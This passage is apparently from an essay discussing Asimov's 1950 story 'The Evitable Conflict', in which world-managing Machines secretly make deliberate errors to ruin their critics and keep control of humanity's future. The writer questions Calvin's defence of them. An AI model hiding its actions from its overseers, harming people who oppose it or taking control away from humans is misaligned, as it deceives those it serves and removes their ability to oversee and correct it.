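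Asimov imagined an extreme version of this in "The Evitable Conflict", published in June 1950. In 2052, four Machines manage the world's economy, one for each region. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, discovers that they have been making small errors. He suspects that a group called the Society for Humanity is disobeying the Machines' instructions in order to discredit them. Susan Calvin, a robot expert, tells him that the errors are deliberate. The Machines have concluded that people need them, so they are damaging their opponents' careers and companies, and they keep this secret to avoid provoking anger. People can still disobey, but the Machines take disobedience into account.

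Byerley is horrified that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, because economic forces and the weather always decided. That comparison seems too generous to the Machines, because they pick out their critics and ruin them, which the weather doesn't do. The Machines also don't give Byerley any reasons to argue with, as QT-1 did for Powell.
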